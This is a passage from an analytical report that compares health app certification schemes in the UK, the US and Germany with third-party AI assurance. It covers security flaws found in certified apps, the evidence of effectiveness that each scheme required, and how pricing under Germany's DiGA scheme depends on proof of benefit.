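# Lessons from health app certification for third-party AI model assurance

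## What is health app certification, and why compare it with AI assurance?

In health app certification, an organization checks health and wellness software, usually a phone app, against stated criteria and gives a public mark to the apps that meet them. The mark may be a logo, a letter grade or a place in an official library. The practice took shape in 2013, when Happtique (2013), a New York company that wanted doctors to prescribe apps, published its certification standards in February. In March the National Health Service in England opened a Health Apps Library, which NHS England (2013) presented as an "NHS stamp of approval to apps so users know they are safe". Companies, charities, a German regulator and the international standards body ISO later built their own schemes, and several schemes have since closed. Outside organizations now offer audits and badges for AI systems with much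 the same promise.

### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

There are more than 350,000 health apps on the market, according to a count cited in *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 Health App Quality* (Frey, Matei and colleagues, 2025), and their most important properties are not visible on the screen. *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues, 2015) points out that users cannot see into an app or the online services behind it, so they have to trust that their data is handled carefully. A mood diary that sends its entries over the internet in plain text looks the same as one that encrypts them. Effectiveness is also hard to judge, because someone who sleeps better after a month with a sleep app cannot know how they would have slept without it.

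App stores offer two signals, star ratings and download counts. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Don't judge a book or health app by its cover*, compared both with expert scores for 881 Android health apps. The scores, out of 100, came from the Organisation for the Review of Care and Health Applications (ORCHA), a British company that reviews apps for clinical assurance, data privacy and user experience. The overall score had a rank correlation of −0.024 with stars and −0.011 with downloads, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The median score was 60 for the 608 apps with four stars or more and 59 for the eight apps with fewer than two.

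The study used ORCHA's scores as its benchmark and some of its authors worked at ORCHA, so the result cannot establish that those scores are right. It does suggest that star ratings and structured reviews measure different things. Earlier studies using other measures, including the academic Mobile App Rating Scale, also found no significant correlation with star ratings, which makes the result harder to attribute to ORCHA's questionnaire alone.

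A certification mark lets people rely on a single examination of an app by someone with the necessary skill and access. How far they can rely on it depends on choices that most of them never see.

### The steps of a scheme

Any certification scheme must specify its criteria, what evidence is acceptable, who assesses that evidence, how they decide, what the badge shows, what checks follow certification (surveillance), and when the badge is removed (withdrawal).

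The main choice in setting certification criteria is whether to require evidence that an app works. The first NHS library did not require it. Thomas Meek reported in Digital Health News in 2015 that developers only had to state that their apps were safe, relevant and compliant with the Data Protection Act. Germany does require evidence for its directory of reimbursable apps, known as DiGA after the German for "digital health applications". BfArM, the federal regulator for drugs and medical devices, examines the maker's evidence of a positive healthcare effect, which means an improvement in patients' health or in their ability to deal with their disease.

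Schemes that look alike from outside differ greatly in whether they rely on self-declarations, documents or tests. For data transmission, the first NHS library accepted the developer's own declaration plus proof of registration with the UK data protection regulator, as Huckvale and colleagues learned through a freedom of information request. Happtique chose Intertek, a commercial testing firm, to test apps against its technical standards. Much app review lies between these two and consists of reading documents. ORCHA's reviewers answer about 300 questions, mostly yes or no, and the examples in *Grouping Digital Health Apps Based on Their Quality and User Ratings* include whether a privacy policy is clearly available and whether there is a statement about user feedback during design. A reviewer can answer such questions accurately without learning what the app does with anyone's data.

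NHS Digital contracted an outside firm, Our Mobile Health, to assess apps for the second NHS library, according to ITPro's *NHS calls for developers to submit digital healthcare apps*. *The Model of Gamification Principles for Digital Health Interventions* describes how PsyberGuide, an American project that rated mental health apps, used trained undergraduate and master's students to score credibility by consensus. Thorough reviews take a lot of work. Frey and colleagues had assessors in five countries test an 81-question review on 24 apps. In the last round, the median app took an assessor 8 hours and 46 minutes, and its developer needed about as long to prepare the documents. At that pace, assessing the 350,000 apps on the market would take about three million hours, not counting reassessment after updates. Existing libraries are much smaller, with a median of 45 products across 24 assessment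 organisations in a review that Frey and colleagues cite.

An early overview, *Mobile medical and health apps* (2013), already called rating every app "probably impossible" and treated consumer education as the first defence. The arithmetic supports the claim about rating, but the case for education is weaker because even well-informed users can't see whether an app encrypts its traffic.

Certifiers must also choose who pays them, and every option has drawbacks. Happtique planned to charge developers $2,000 to $3,000 per application, MedCity News reported in *Will mHealth certification process weed out the weak apps?*, so its income would have come from the companies it was judging. PsyberGuide avoided depending on developers because a charity, One Mind (2020), funded it, but it later "ceased operations for lack of funding", according to *Describing the Framework for AI Tool Assessment in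 Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2024). ORCHA sells public bodies access to its reviews and assessments on demand.

The decision may be a pass or fail, as at Happtique, or a score. Assessors can lower the standard for a pass when they have too many apps to review. Diarmaid Crean of Public Health England, who was helping to design a successor to the first NHS library, told a conference in 2015 that the library's staff "had to drop the bar" because of the volume of submissions. ORCHA gives developers time to contest their scores and will amend a finding if they supply further relevant information.

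Badges vary in how much information they give. A listing in an app library shows only that the app passed. ISO's *Health software* (2021) is a technical specification, numbered 82304-2, written with the European standards body CEN. Its label grades an app from A to E overall and in each quality domain, backed by a full report. The label's designers tested it with people with low health literacy in the Netherlands, Egypt and Mexico.

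Surveillance matters because apps change. Happtique's certificate was valid for two years but covered only the version that the developer had submitted, so it was unclear what the badge meant after an update. Frey and colleagues still list how to handle reassessments as future work. Users may also not find out when an app's certification is withdrawn. When the first NHS library closed, NHS England had no download figures because outside sites hosted the apps. In Germany, removal at least has a financial consequence, because an app must be listed for statutory health insurance to reimburse it, according to Serviceportal Bremen, a government information site.

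### Certification, accreditation and device approval

The literature uses these words loosely. Certification is a body's statement that a product or organisation meets stated criteria. Accreditation, strictly, is a higher body's approval of the certifier. *The certification of health apps* (Kalra and Kolitsi, 2023) describes how the two are kept separate in Label2Enable, an EU project to put the ISO label into practice. Assessment organisations first gain accreditation, then examine apps under a scheme that follows ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certification. Many authors write "accredited apps" when they mean "certified apps". A rating is a score or grade, with or without a pass mark; PsyberGuide gave ratings but said they were not endorsements. A label displays a rating or certificate, and the ISO label's design is modelled on the EU energy label used on refrigerators.

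Approval as a medical device is different because it is a legal condition of sale. Community Pharmacy England's *Apps* (2017) explains that in the UK, an app that supports diagnosis or treatment decisions, such as a dosage calculator, is a device and must carry a CE mark, the maker's sign of conformity. According to ISO, most health apps fall outside device law. Many of the rest are in class I, the EU's lowest risk class, where the maker assesses its own product and declares that it conforms, without an outside check. In higher classes, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the device. Frey and colleagues note that even then, data privacy is not usually examined independently, and the CE mark is the only public output. A hospital has to find out some other way whether the app is easy to use and how strong its evidence is.

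A CE mark also does not oblige any health system to use or pay for an app. Many European countries first run a further assessment of its clinical and economic benefit. Voluntary certification developed in areas that device law does not cover, and newer EU law covers only a small part of them. The European Health Data Space, the EU's health data regulation, will require a label for wellness apps that claim to exchange data with electronic health records. However, *Testing health app quality labels* (Hoogendoorn, 2026) describes this label as a self-declaration focused on interoperability and security.

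### The main schemes

Four of the seven schemes in the table no longer certify or rate anything. Happtique, which belonged to the for-profit arm of the Greater New York Hospital Association, shut its programme in December 2013 after an outside firm exposed security faults in certified apps, as Dolan reported in *SocialWellth acquires health app certification company Happtique*. SocialWellth revived the name in 2016 for a curated app platform, according to MedCity News' *From the ashes of Happtique, we're seeing a health app curation revival* (2016). The first NHS library went offline on 16 October 2015, at the end of what its website called a "period of testing" (quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS health apps library to close*, 2015).

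Its successor appeared in beta in April 2017, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Apps Library moving from beta to live*. Wired-Gov's *Apps Library assessment portal launches* reports that approved assessors checked apps in nine categories, including clinical safety and data security. The NHS decommissioned this library too, in December 2021, according to HBW Insight's *UK Health Service Not Taking Full Advantage Of Digital Self-Care Apps*.

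A questionnaire for buyers, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), replaced it. The developer fills in the questionnaire, and the NHS or care organisation that wants the product carries out the assessment, as NHS England's *How to use the DTAC* explains. A version with a quarter fewer questions replaced the earlier form in April 2026, according to the NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance* (2026). A public list may yet return, since the UK Government's *Digitising the NHS* promises a "Health Store" marketplace of approved products for December 2028.

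The German directory and the ISO label are still running, but at very different stages. BfArM can list an app provisionally while its maker gathers evidence. Of the 60 apps it had provisionally listed by the end of 2025, 34 later gained a permanent listing and 16 were removed for lack of evidence, according to statutory insurers' figures quoted by BVMed, a trade association. CORDIS's *Adopting ISO 82304-2 and a trusted EU mHealth label* reported in 2024 that ISO labels "can now be issued", but the project meant to spread them was still a funding proposal in June 2026.

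| Scheme | Owner | Evidence required | Status, December 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happtique, 2013 | Hospital association's commercial arm | Technical tests and expert content review | Certification ended December 2013 | Happtique; Dolan |
| NHS Health Apps Library, 2013–2015 | NHS England | Largely developers' declarations | Closed | Huckvale and colleagues; Digital Health News |
| NHS Apps Library, 2017–2021 | NHS bodies | Questionnaire checked by approved assessors | Closed; buyers use DTAC | Wired-Gov; HBW Insight |
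| ORCHA, reviews from 2021 or earlier | Private company | About 300 questions, at least two reviewers | Operating | Hyzy and colleagues; ORCHA |
| PsyberGuide, 2013 | One Mind, a charity | Research evidence, privacy practices, user experience | Closed by October 2024 | One Mind; Golden and Aboujaoude |
| DiGA directory, 2020 | BfArM, the German regulator | Proof of healthcare benefit, at once or after a trial period | Operating | BfArM; Serviceportal Bremen |
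| CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 label, 2021 | ISO and CEN | Developer's documents and access to the app | Specification confirmed February 2026; wider roll-out at proposal stage | ISO; Hoogendoorn |

### Third-party AI assurance

Third-party AI assurance is the evaluation, audit or certification of an AI model, product or developer by an outside body. The first party is the developer and the second is the customer, so the term excludes a company's own safety tests and a hospital's checks before a purchase. Outside bodies examine a more varied set of things in AI than they do with apps. An evaluator may test a model's behaviour, an auditor may review only how the company manages risk, and a certifier may put a badge on a finished product.

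The two fields already overlap. Golden and Aboujaoude set out a scoring scale for AI mental health tools that uses PsyberGuide's three headings and adds others, such as crisis management and users' control over their personal data. Kalra and Kolitsi warn that existing app assessments are poorly suited to products that contain AI.

App certifiers and AI assessors work under similar conditions. Both judge software that changes fast and that its users cannot inspect, and the software's maker often pays for the assessment. If those conditions caused the problems with health apps, AI assurance is likely to have the same problems. If the cause was something else, such as thousands of small developers submitting more apps than an understaffed library could handle, fewer of the lessons apply, because only a handful of companies build the leading AI models. Scheme design also cannot remove one difference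 between the two kinds of software. Under ISO's definition, every health app has an intended use that an assessor can check it against, whereas a general-purpose language model has no single use.

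## Did certified apps protect their users' data?

Certified apps often failed to protect their users' data. Outsiders have published security tests of apps from three schemes (Happtique, the first NHS library and the German DiGA directory), and each time they found faults that exposed personal data. Published tests may overstate how common such faults are, because testers who find none are less likely to publish. This concern applies least to the NHS library, where researchers tested nearly every app.

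### Happtique

Happtique spent well over a year on its criteria, which covered operability, privacy, security and content. It released a draft in July 2012, took comments from the public and federal agencies, and published the final version in February 2013. Intertek handled the technical tests, and experts from professional bodies handled the content review. The Association of American Medical Colleges, for example, was responsible for medical education apps.

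Harold Smith III, who ran the health software company Monkton Health, criticised the programme within days. Telecare Aware's *Happtique halts app certification on data security concerns* reports that he published a critique on 2 March 2013 in which he questioned why the panel behind the criteria had no security expert. He also contacted Happtique directly, without result.

Happtique (2013) announced its first 19 certified apps on 2 December. Each had passed Intertek's tests and then a review by clinical experts. Corey Ackerman, the company's president, said patients and doctors who saw the seal would "know that they can trust the app". A version of Happtique's release in Health Data Management puts the number of apps at 18, while Dolan, in *Happtique suspends mobile health app certification program*, puts it at 16, apparently based on Smith's blog. Dolan adds that only ten companies took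 part.

Smith picked two of the apps at random, MyNetDiary's Diabetes Tracker and TactioHealth5. Both stored usernames and passwords on the phone as plain text and left health data unencrypted. He then tried a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker's computer poses as the app to the server and as the server to the app, and reads everything sent between them. Telecare Aware reports that both apps failed this test, while Dolan reports that only one lacked HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Both accounts can be true, because an app can encrypt its traffic without checking that it has reached the real server.

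Smith told the companies about the faults before he published them on 10 and 11 December. The technology news site VentureBeat quotes him as saying he waited eight days in one case and three in the other. He must therefore have found the first faults within about a day of Happtique's announcement. By 13 December Happtique had suspended its list of certified apps. In MedCity News's article *Happtique suspends mhealth app certification program after software developer exposes security shortcomings*, MyNetDiary's chief executive said the company had already encrypted its credentials, switched to HTTPS and put the update in the App Store.

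Smith's sample of two apps was small, but both were faulty, so several others probably had similar problems, provided he chose the two at random. If only four of the 19 apps had been faulty, a random draw of two would have picked only faulty apps about 3.5% of the time. With ten faulty apps, it would have done so 26% of the time.

It is harder to say why Intertek missed them. Happtique conceded in its statement that "current testing methodologies" did not properly evaluate its own standards, but did not say what the testers had done. The criteria already covered data security, so the problem was that the tests did not adequately check them. MedCity News pointed out that the developers' fees could make the seal look like a rubber stamp, but none of these accounts offers evidence that the fees made Intertek lenient. A poor test plan would be enough to explain the failure. Ackerman told VentureBeat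 that certification "is not a product; it's an iterative process", which is hard to reconcile with the promise he had made about the seal less than two weeks earlier.

### How researchers tested the NHS library

Huckvale and colleagues wanted to know whether the Happtique episode was an isolated case. They tested 79 of the 88 apps that were in the NHS Health Apps Library in July 2013. They excluded, for example, apps that would not download or start and apps that cost more than $50. Twelve of the 79 were NHS-branded.

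Testing ran from August 2013 to January 2014. Two researchers invented users, filled in the apps' forms and diaries with plausible details, and worked through every screen. They then kept using the apps, some daily and others occasionally, because an app may send data only after a delay.

Meanwhile, the researchers routed the phones' internet traffic through their own equipment, which kept a copy, much as in Smith's attack. They also changed the test phones' settings so that they could read encrypted traffic. They could therefore see both what an app sent and whether a stranger on the same network could have read it. At the end, they copied the files from each phone to a computer and looked for personal data stored without encryption.

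Two researchers also coded each app's privacy policy against guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, and compared the policy's commitments with what the app had done.

### What the NHS apps did with personal data

The table gives the main results from Huckvale and colleagues. The denominators differ between rows because some faults are possible only in some apps. For example, only apps that send personal data can send it insecurely.

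| Problem | Apps affected | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Sent identifying data without encryption | 23 | 35 that sent identifying data |
| Sent identifying and health data together without encryption | 4 | 12 that sent health or other sensitive data |
| Stored personal or sensitive data without encryption | 42 | 42 that stored such data |
| Left account details easy to read on the phone | 11 | 21 with a password or PIN |
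| Had no privacy policy | 26 | 79 tested |
| Sent identifying data but had no privacy policy | 7 | 35 that sent identifying data |
| Sent data that the privacy policy did not mention | 38 | 49 that sent data and had a policy |
| Server accepted unencrypted connections | 16 | 27 with a server interface for the app |
| Server gave out users' data without authorization | 2 | 27 with a server interface for the app |

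Of the 79 apps tested, 70 communicated with online services, most of them to fetch content. Only 35 sent anything that strongly identified the user, and 23 of those sent it without encryption. That is 66% of the apps that sent identifying data and 29% of all the apps tested. Press accounts often get this wrong. The BBC's *NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data* reported that 70 apps sent personal data and 23 of them did so unencrypted, which doubles the number of apps sending identifying data and halves the share that failed to encrypt it, from 66% to 33%. The mistake traces back to the press release from Imperial College London, where Huckvale worked, which put the 23 next to the 70 and left out the 35.

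An app picked at random from the library had a 29% chance of having this fault. The 66% figure is a better measure of whether developers who handled identifying data took basic care of it, and most did not.

The exposed data included email addresses (five apps), login details (five), full names (two) and dates of birth (two). Huckvale and colleagues thought identity theft was a bigger danger than having medical details exposed, because a stolen password may also open someone's email or bank account. Four apps exposed health information together with strong identifiers, two by sending it to the developer's server and two by sending it to another company's cloud service. Two other apps, both research projects, sent unencrypted data about weight or substance use with weaker identifiers.

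Storage on the phone was worse in one sense, because no app encrypted the data it kept there. Anyone who copied the files from a lost phone could read them, even if the app had a password or PIN. Twenty-one apps did, and their users could reasonably have assumed that it protected their entries. This finding is probably the most dated. Huckvale and colleagues noted that makers of phone operating systems were already planning to encrypt stored data by default, whereas encryption in transit would remain the developer's job.

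No app sent data that its policy had explicitly promised not to send, but the policies promised little. Among the 49 apps that sent data and had a policy, only two handled data entirely as the policy described, and 23 did not fully disclose that they sent strong identifiers. Forty-eight apps had a policy on an associated website, but only eight of those policies referred to the app specifically.

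About three-quarters of the free apps had a privacy policy, compared with 43% of the paid ones. Huckvale and colleagues could see no reason for such a gap if the library applied the same rules to every app.

Advertising was a smaller problem. Fourteen apps sent information to advertisers or marketers, mostly through tracking code in web pages that the apps displayed. None deliberately sent them names or other strong identifiers, although five risked revealing what users had searched for or read.

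The two critical faults were on servers. One service had no access control, so it returned a user's records to anyone who sent a correctly formed request. The other was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts altered commands into the queries an app sends to a database. The researchers confirmed this fault by retrieving the records of a second invented user, without accessing real people's data. They had designed the study around the phones and had no access to the servers, so there may well have been more faults of this type.

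### Why certification missed these faults

The ICO registration that the library asked for was weak evidence. UK law already required it of anyone who processed personal data, and an organisation could register without anybody looking at its app.

The developer's declaration had a different weakness, since developers can only declare what they know. Huckvale and colleagues found no sign of malice. A developer who had never checked their app's traffic could fill in the form honestly while the app sent passwords in plain text. A stricter form or a penalty for lying would not have helped much in such cases.

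But self-declaration cannot fully explain the faults, because Happtique paid for tests and its apps had them too. An outside tester does little good without inspecting the stored files and the network traffic. All of the faults appeared on a public list of the top ten mobile security risks, and Huckvale and colleagues judged that most of the privacy problems took little technical knowledge to uncover. As Smith showed with his two apps, a competent check for plain-text passwords would have taken a certifier far less effort than the six-month study did.

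At the time, AppSaludable, a certification programme run by the regional health quality agency in Andalusia, set explicit privacy criteria and combined the developer's self-assessment with a formal evaluation. Huckvale and colleagues knew of no independent test of its certified apps, so the most useful comparison is missing.

### What the NHS study can and cannot show

The study had no control group of uncertified apps, so it cannot show that certification had no effect. The certified apps could have been poor and still better than the average health app. Huckvale and colleagues remarked that health apps seemed little better than ordinary apps in their privacy policies, but they based this on a separate survey by privacy regulators, which covered different apps and used different methods.

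The study doesn't need a control group to show that the badge was unreliable, because the NHS had told the public that the listed apps were safe and had intended them to comply with data protection law. Huckvale made the same point to the BBC, saying that the results would not have been surprising for health apps in general.

The scheme was only four months old when the researchers took their sample. They installed no updates during the test, which kept conditions constant but meant they would have missed any fixes. They sent details of the vulnerabilities to the library in November 2014, and NHS England later told the BBC that it had removed some apps and made other developers update theirs.

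Huckvale and a co-author, Josip Car, had a conflict of interest because they had developed one of the 79 apps. A colleague who had not worked on that app assessed it, and someone outside the research group checked the result. A single app could not have changed the overall findings.

The rates are from 2013, and health apps have changed since. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that the apps it covers sent their data over HTTPS but also connected to many outside trackers, most of which profile users for advertising. Some old faults persist. *Your Doctor is Spying on You* (2025) counts 22 healthcare apps that accept any security certificate a server presents, which leaves them open to the kind of interception Smith used. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026) focuses on three other threats: permissions an app does not need, data collection before the user consents,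 and collection beyond what the user agreed to.

These studies cover health apps in general, so they cannot show whether certified apps protect data better. They do suggest that a certifier who tested only for the faults seen in 2013 would now miss much of the risk, because an app can encrypt all the data it sends and still send it to an advertiser.

### Flaws in German prescription apps

Outsiders found serious flaws within weeks of the launch of Germany's directory, which should have been harder to get into with an insecure app. The law required data protection and state-of-the-art security, a federal regulator reviewed each application, and every listed app was already a CE-marked medical device.

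BfArM listed the first two apps in early October 2020. On 22 October, the data protection authority of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate issued a warning, *Vorsicht bei Gesundheits-Apps* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020). Security experts had found that attackers could identify users of one of the apps as anxiety patients and, in the worst case, take over their accounts. The app was Velibra, according to *Schlagwort*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

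The authority and its counterparts had criticised the procedure before because BfArM accepted the makers' own statements on data protection without having an independent body verify them. Helmut Eiermann, the authority's deputy head, now said that the procedure was unfit to ensure that listed apps complied with data protection law.

*Apps on Prescription?!* (2020), by the German security firm ERNW, examined the rules more closely, based on a review the firm had carried out for the Federal Chamber of Psychotherapists. Makers answered the security questionnaire with yes or no and had to explain an answer only when they marked a requirement as not applicable. They did not have to describe their security design. The rules required penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system, only for apps with high protection needs.

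ERNW's main objection was that vulnerabilities often arise where a system doesn't behave as intended, and a questionnaire that records the intended behavior can hardly detect this. What happened in 2022 supports the argument, although one could suspect ERNW of promoting its own line of work, since the firm has experience in penetration testing and recommended such testing for every part of a complex app.

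That spring a hacker collective called Zerforschung tested apps in the directory and found flaws in two. The fullest account is *Security problems found in two DiGAs*, a blog post by Chino.io, which sells compliance services to app makers. The post identifies the apps as Novego, for depression, and Cankado, for people with breast cancer.

Novego let users download their own data, to meet the right to data portability under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The download link ended in the user's ID, a short number, and anyone who changed the number got another user's file. The file held that person's email address, gender, therapy programme and self-test results. An assessor who asked only whether users could export their data would have missed this flaw.

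In Cankado, anyone could register as a doctor and open other people's records, because parts of the server did not check what an account was allowed to see. The flaw exposed the data of a four-digit number of patients and doctors, including diagnoses, medical records, results from clinical studies and passwords in plain text. Zerforschung's report on the flaw is among the papers that the freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat released as *Ablauf der Adressierung der DiGA-Schwachstelle bzgl. Datensicherheit*. The app's name is blacked out in the papers, but the disease and the details match Cankado.

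According to the same papers, Zerforschung sent its report on 14 April 2022 to the maker, BfArM, a state data protection authority and CERT-Bund, the federal computer emergency team. The maker missed the report because it landed in its spam folder. BfArM demanded a statement on 19 April, a phone call cleared up the confusion on 20 April, and the maker fixed the flaw that day. On 4 May, Zerforschung reported a second flaw, which followed from the data leaked through the first.

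Novego fixed its fault in only three hours, but according to Chino.io, the flaws had gone unaddressed for around 500 days. Finding them was evidently the harder part, and BfArM's document review had not included a penetration test. Recording an app's traffic would have caught Happtique's faults, but it might not have been enough here, because the tester also has to log in as one user and try to fetch another's data.

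Chino.io counted 31 listed apps at the time but did not report how many of them Zerforschung had tested. The two known failures are therefore a minimum, and they don't establish a failure rate of two in 31.

### The security certificate that followed

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued the first version of its security standard for health apps, TR-03161, in April 2020, before the country had listed any health apps. The cover of the standard, *Sicherheitsanforderungen an digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2020), carried the words "Trial Use".

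Making the certificate compulsory took much longer. GUTcert's *Information Security for Digital Health Applications* gives January 2023 as the original deadline for makers to obtain a data security certificate. The ordinance later set the date at January 2024, in wording that a draft amendment from the federal health ministry would now delete (Bundesgesundheitsministerium, 2025). According to TÜVIT's *We secure digital health. IT-Security for DiGA and DiPA*, the duty to hold a TR-03161 certificate applied from 1 January 2025. That was more than four years after the Velibra warning. The original deadline suggests that lawmakers had planned the certificate before Zerforschung's reports, so the 2022 flaws may have strengthened the case for the rule without prompting it.

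Under the new procedure, a maker's own yes-or-no answer no longer decides whether an app counts as secure. Euro Security's *Applications in the healthcare sector* explains that TÜVIT, a testing company, holds an accreditation for the standard, and that the BSI issues the certificate if the app meets the requirements. The standard covers web applications and servers as well as the app on the phone. This matters because examining only the phone would not have revealed the Novego and Cankado flaws.

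The part of the standard on mobile apps alone has 151 requirements in eleven categories, according to Hippler's master's thesis, *Anforderungsanalyse und Bewertung der Technischen Richtlinien des BSI für digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGAs)* (2023). Hippler went through them one by one and found some redundant, some contradictory and some so general that a maker could not tell what the BSI expected. The standard often refers to the state of the art without defining it.

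Data protection is to have its own certificate. Journal MED's *BfArM stärkt mit neuen Prüfkriterien den Datenschutz bei digitalen Gesundheitsanwendungen* reports that BfArM has published the test criteria, which cover the GDPR and the additional rules for digital health applications. A separate certificate makes sense because a secure server can still hold data that its owner should not have collected.

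The certificate's effect on security is unproven. Apps have needed it for less than two years, and the best evidence would come from outsiders like Zerforschung attacking the apps again. Under a pilot that started with health apps in February 2026, the BSI can now certify a maker's update process instead of each new version, according to VATupdate's *BSI introduces process certification for faster ongoing compliance of secure software updates* (2026).

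Manufacturers have complained mostly about the cost and timing. In its 2025 letter *Dringender Handlungsbedarf*, SVDGV, the German association of digital health companies, supported high data security but called the situation a threat to the survival of some manufacturers. The trade association Pharma Deutschland objected that a manufacturer must already have the certificate when it applies for a provisional listing, which undercuts a procedure designed to get apps to patients quickly. Both associations have a stake in the rules, but the objection about timing has some force because a small company has to pay for the security examination before it knows whether insurers will reimburse its app.

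Pharma Deutschland also proposed that patients who ask for it should be able to consent to a normal or lower level of security. That would return the judgement to patients, who are least able to make it. For example, a patient with breast cancer had no way of knowing that a stranger could register as a doctor and read her file.

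## Did certified apps have evidence that they worked?

Certified apps usually had evidence that they worked only if the scheme required it. Few of the depression and anxiety apps in the first NHS library offered any data on patients' outcomes, and only a small share of the mental health apps that ORCHA reviewed had been tested in a randomised controlled trial. Every app with a permanent listing in Germany's DiGA directory has had such a trial, but those trials have weaknesses, and the directory holds only about 60 apps.

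### Where the "85%" comes from

The first NHS app library did not require evidence that apps worked. *App-based psychological interventions* (Leigh and Flatt, 2015) examined the evidence for the library's 27 mental health apps, 14 of which were for depression or anxiety. Four of those 14 offered patient-reported outcomes to support their claims, and only two used validated measures, such as the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety.

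The other 12 apps make up 86% of the 14. Leigh and Flatt concluded that the true clinical value of over 85% of the NHS's mental health apps was "at present impossible to determine". The headline of the press release, carried by Medical Xpress (2015), began "No proof that 85 percent".

The figure means that these apps were unproven, not that they were ineffective. Leigh and Flatt did not test any of the apps on patients, and an app that teaches standard exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy may well help people even if its maker has never measured the effect. In a later article for a general audience, *There's no evidence that most mental health apps actually work*, Leigh (2015) wrote that the count "leaves a question over the effectiveness" of the 12 apps, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

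The figure also covers fewer apps than the original sentence suggests. The library's other 13 mental health apps had other purposes, and Leigh and Flatt did not count how many of those had evidence.

Even the two apps with validated measures had not necessarily been shown to work. A questionnaire can show that users felt better after three months, but people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. The same problem affects an app that Leigh and Flatt praised for its recovery rate of 58%, compared with 44% for the NHS's talking therapy programme. The app's users may have been less ill to begin with, so the comparison cannot show that the app worked better.

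Flatt declared a competing interest as a director of a company that delivers therapy through technology. The paper advised users to look for signs of quality such as Happtique's certification standard, almost two years after Happtique suspended its list of certified apps. Patients had little chance of noticing the suspension if specialists writing about app quality could miss it.

### How Germany's fast-track review works

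Germany made evidence a condition for insurers to pay for an app. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe any app in the directory, and patients with the right diagnosis can also ask their insurer for it directly.

To get an app listed, the manufacturer applies to BfArM, which has three months to assess the application. BfArM checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and then the evidence for a positive healthcare effect. If the proof is complete, the app gets a permanent listing. If the manufacturer has only preliminary data, BfArM can list the app provisionally, provided that the app is in device risk class I or IIa (the two lowest) and the manufacturer submits a plan for a proper study. The manufacturer then has 12 months to deliver the proof, or 24 with an extension. Class IIb apps, which became eligible in 2024, need full proof from the start.

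*Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of positive healthcare effect that the law recognises. The first is a medical benefit, which means better health, better quality of life, a shorter illness or longer survival. The second is a "patient-relevant improvement of structures and processes", which has nine categories, including health literacy, patient safety and sticking to a treatment. In principle, an app could therefore earn a permanent listing by making patients better informed without making them healthier.

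*Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* analysed 35 permanently listed apps and found that the manufacturers had all chosen better health as a primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is designed to test. Nine had also added an improvement in structures or processes.

The rules also require a weaker study than manufacturers submit. The study must compare users with non-users, but it may use existing data. It must also take place in Germany, appear in a public register and involve an independent scientific institute (BVMed, 2026). SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) cites an analysis which found that manufacturers had submitted randomised controlled trials for all permanently listed apps. These trials assign the app at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. SVDGV represents the manufacturers, but Sippli and colleagues, who work at a university, also found that all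 23 approval studies they reviewed were randomised.

### How the price depends on proof

Manufacturers set their own price for the first year. Prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40, according to the annual report of the statutory insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026). A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, retroactively if the provisional period lasts longer. The 40 prices fixed by the end of 2025 averaged €227, 59% less than the manufacturers had charged for the same apps.

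If an app loses its listing without proof that it works, its manufacturer keeps what insurers paid in the first year but normally has to repay what they paid from the 13th month on.

An app therefore needs proof of benefit to go on earning, but the size of the benefit seems to have little influence on how much insurers pay. All 40 fixed prices in GKV-Spitzenverband's tables lie between €185 and €260, mostly for 90 days of use. In the approval trial of the insomnia app somnio, the effect size was 1.79, meaning that the app group ended up 1.79 standard deviations better than the control group. The larger of two trials of deprexis, an app for depression, found an effect size of only 0.39. Insurers pay €225 for somnio and €228 for deprexis. Effect sizes for different illnesses are not strictly comparable, but Sippli and colleagues also observe that the price of an app does not depend on the extent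 of its benefit, whereas the price of a new drug in Germany does.

SVDGV, which represents the manufacturers, also argues that prices should depend on proven benefit. It objects to planned volume discounts because they would make the price depend on the number of prescriptions instead. The narrow range of prices suggests that the extent of the benefit already has little effect on them. Price agreements are supposed to include a performance-related component from 2026.

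### Listed, provisional and withdrawn apps

Of the 74 apps that BfArM had listed by the end of 2025, only 14 had full proof when they entered the directory. Another 34 later moved from a provisional to a permanent listing, but about one in five of these had to accept a narrower scope because they had not proved everything they set out to prove.

The most recent count comes from Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a press release that cites BfArM. It reports 62 apps, 50 of them listed permanently, which leaves 12 listed provisionally.

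| Status | End of 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently listed | 48 | 50 |
| Provisionally listed | 10 | 12 |
| All listed apps | 58 | 62 |
| Withdrawn since 2020 | 16 | At least 17 |

GKV-Spitzenverband states that all 16 withdrawn apps had failed to prove a benefit. This is true in that none had proved one by the time they left, but their reasons for leaving differed. Sippli and colleagues looked up the reasons for the 11 withdrawals up to June 2025. Six apps could not show a positive healthcare effect, one manufacturer could not complete its study, and four apps left at the manufacturer's request.

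A manufacturer that asked to leave may have run out of money, which is plausible because nine manufacturers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025. Or it may have seen disappointing results and preferred to leave before BfArM could turn it down. Anywhere from six to ten of the 11 apps could therefore have had failed evidence. GKV-Spitzenverband gives no such breakdown for the five apps that left later in 2025.

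### A migraine app that failed

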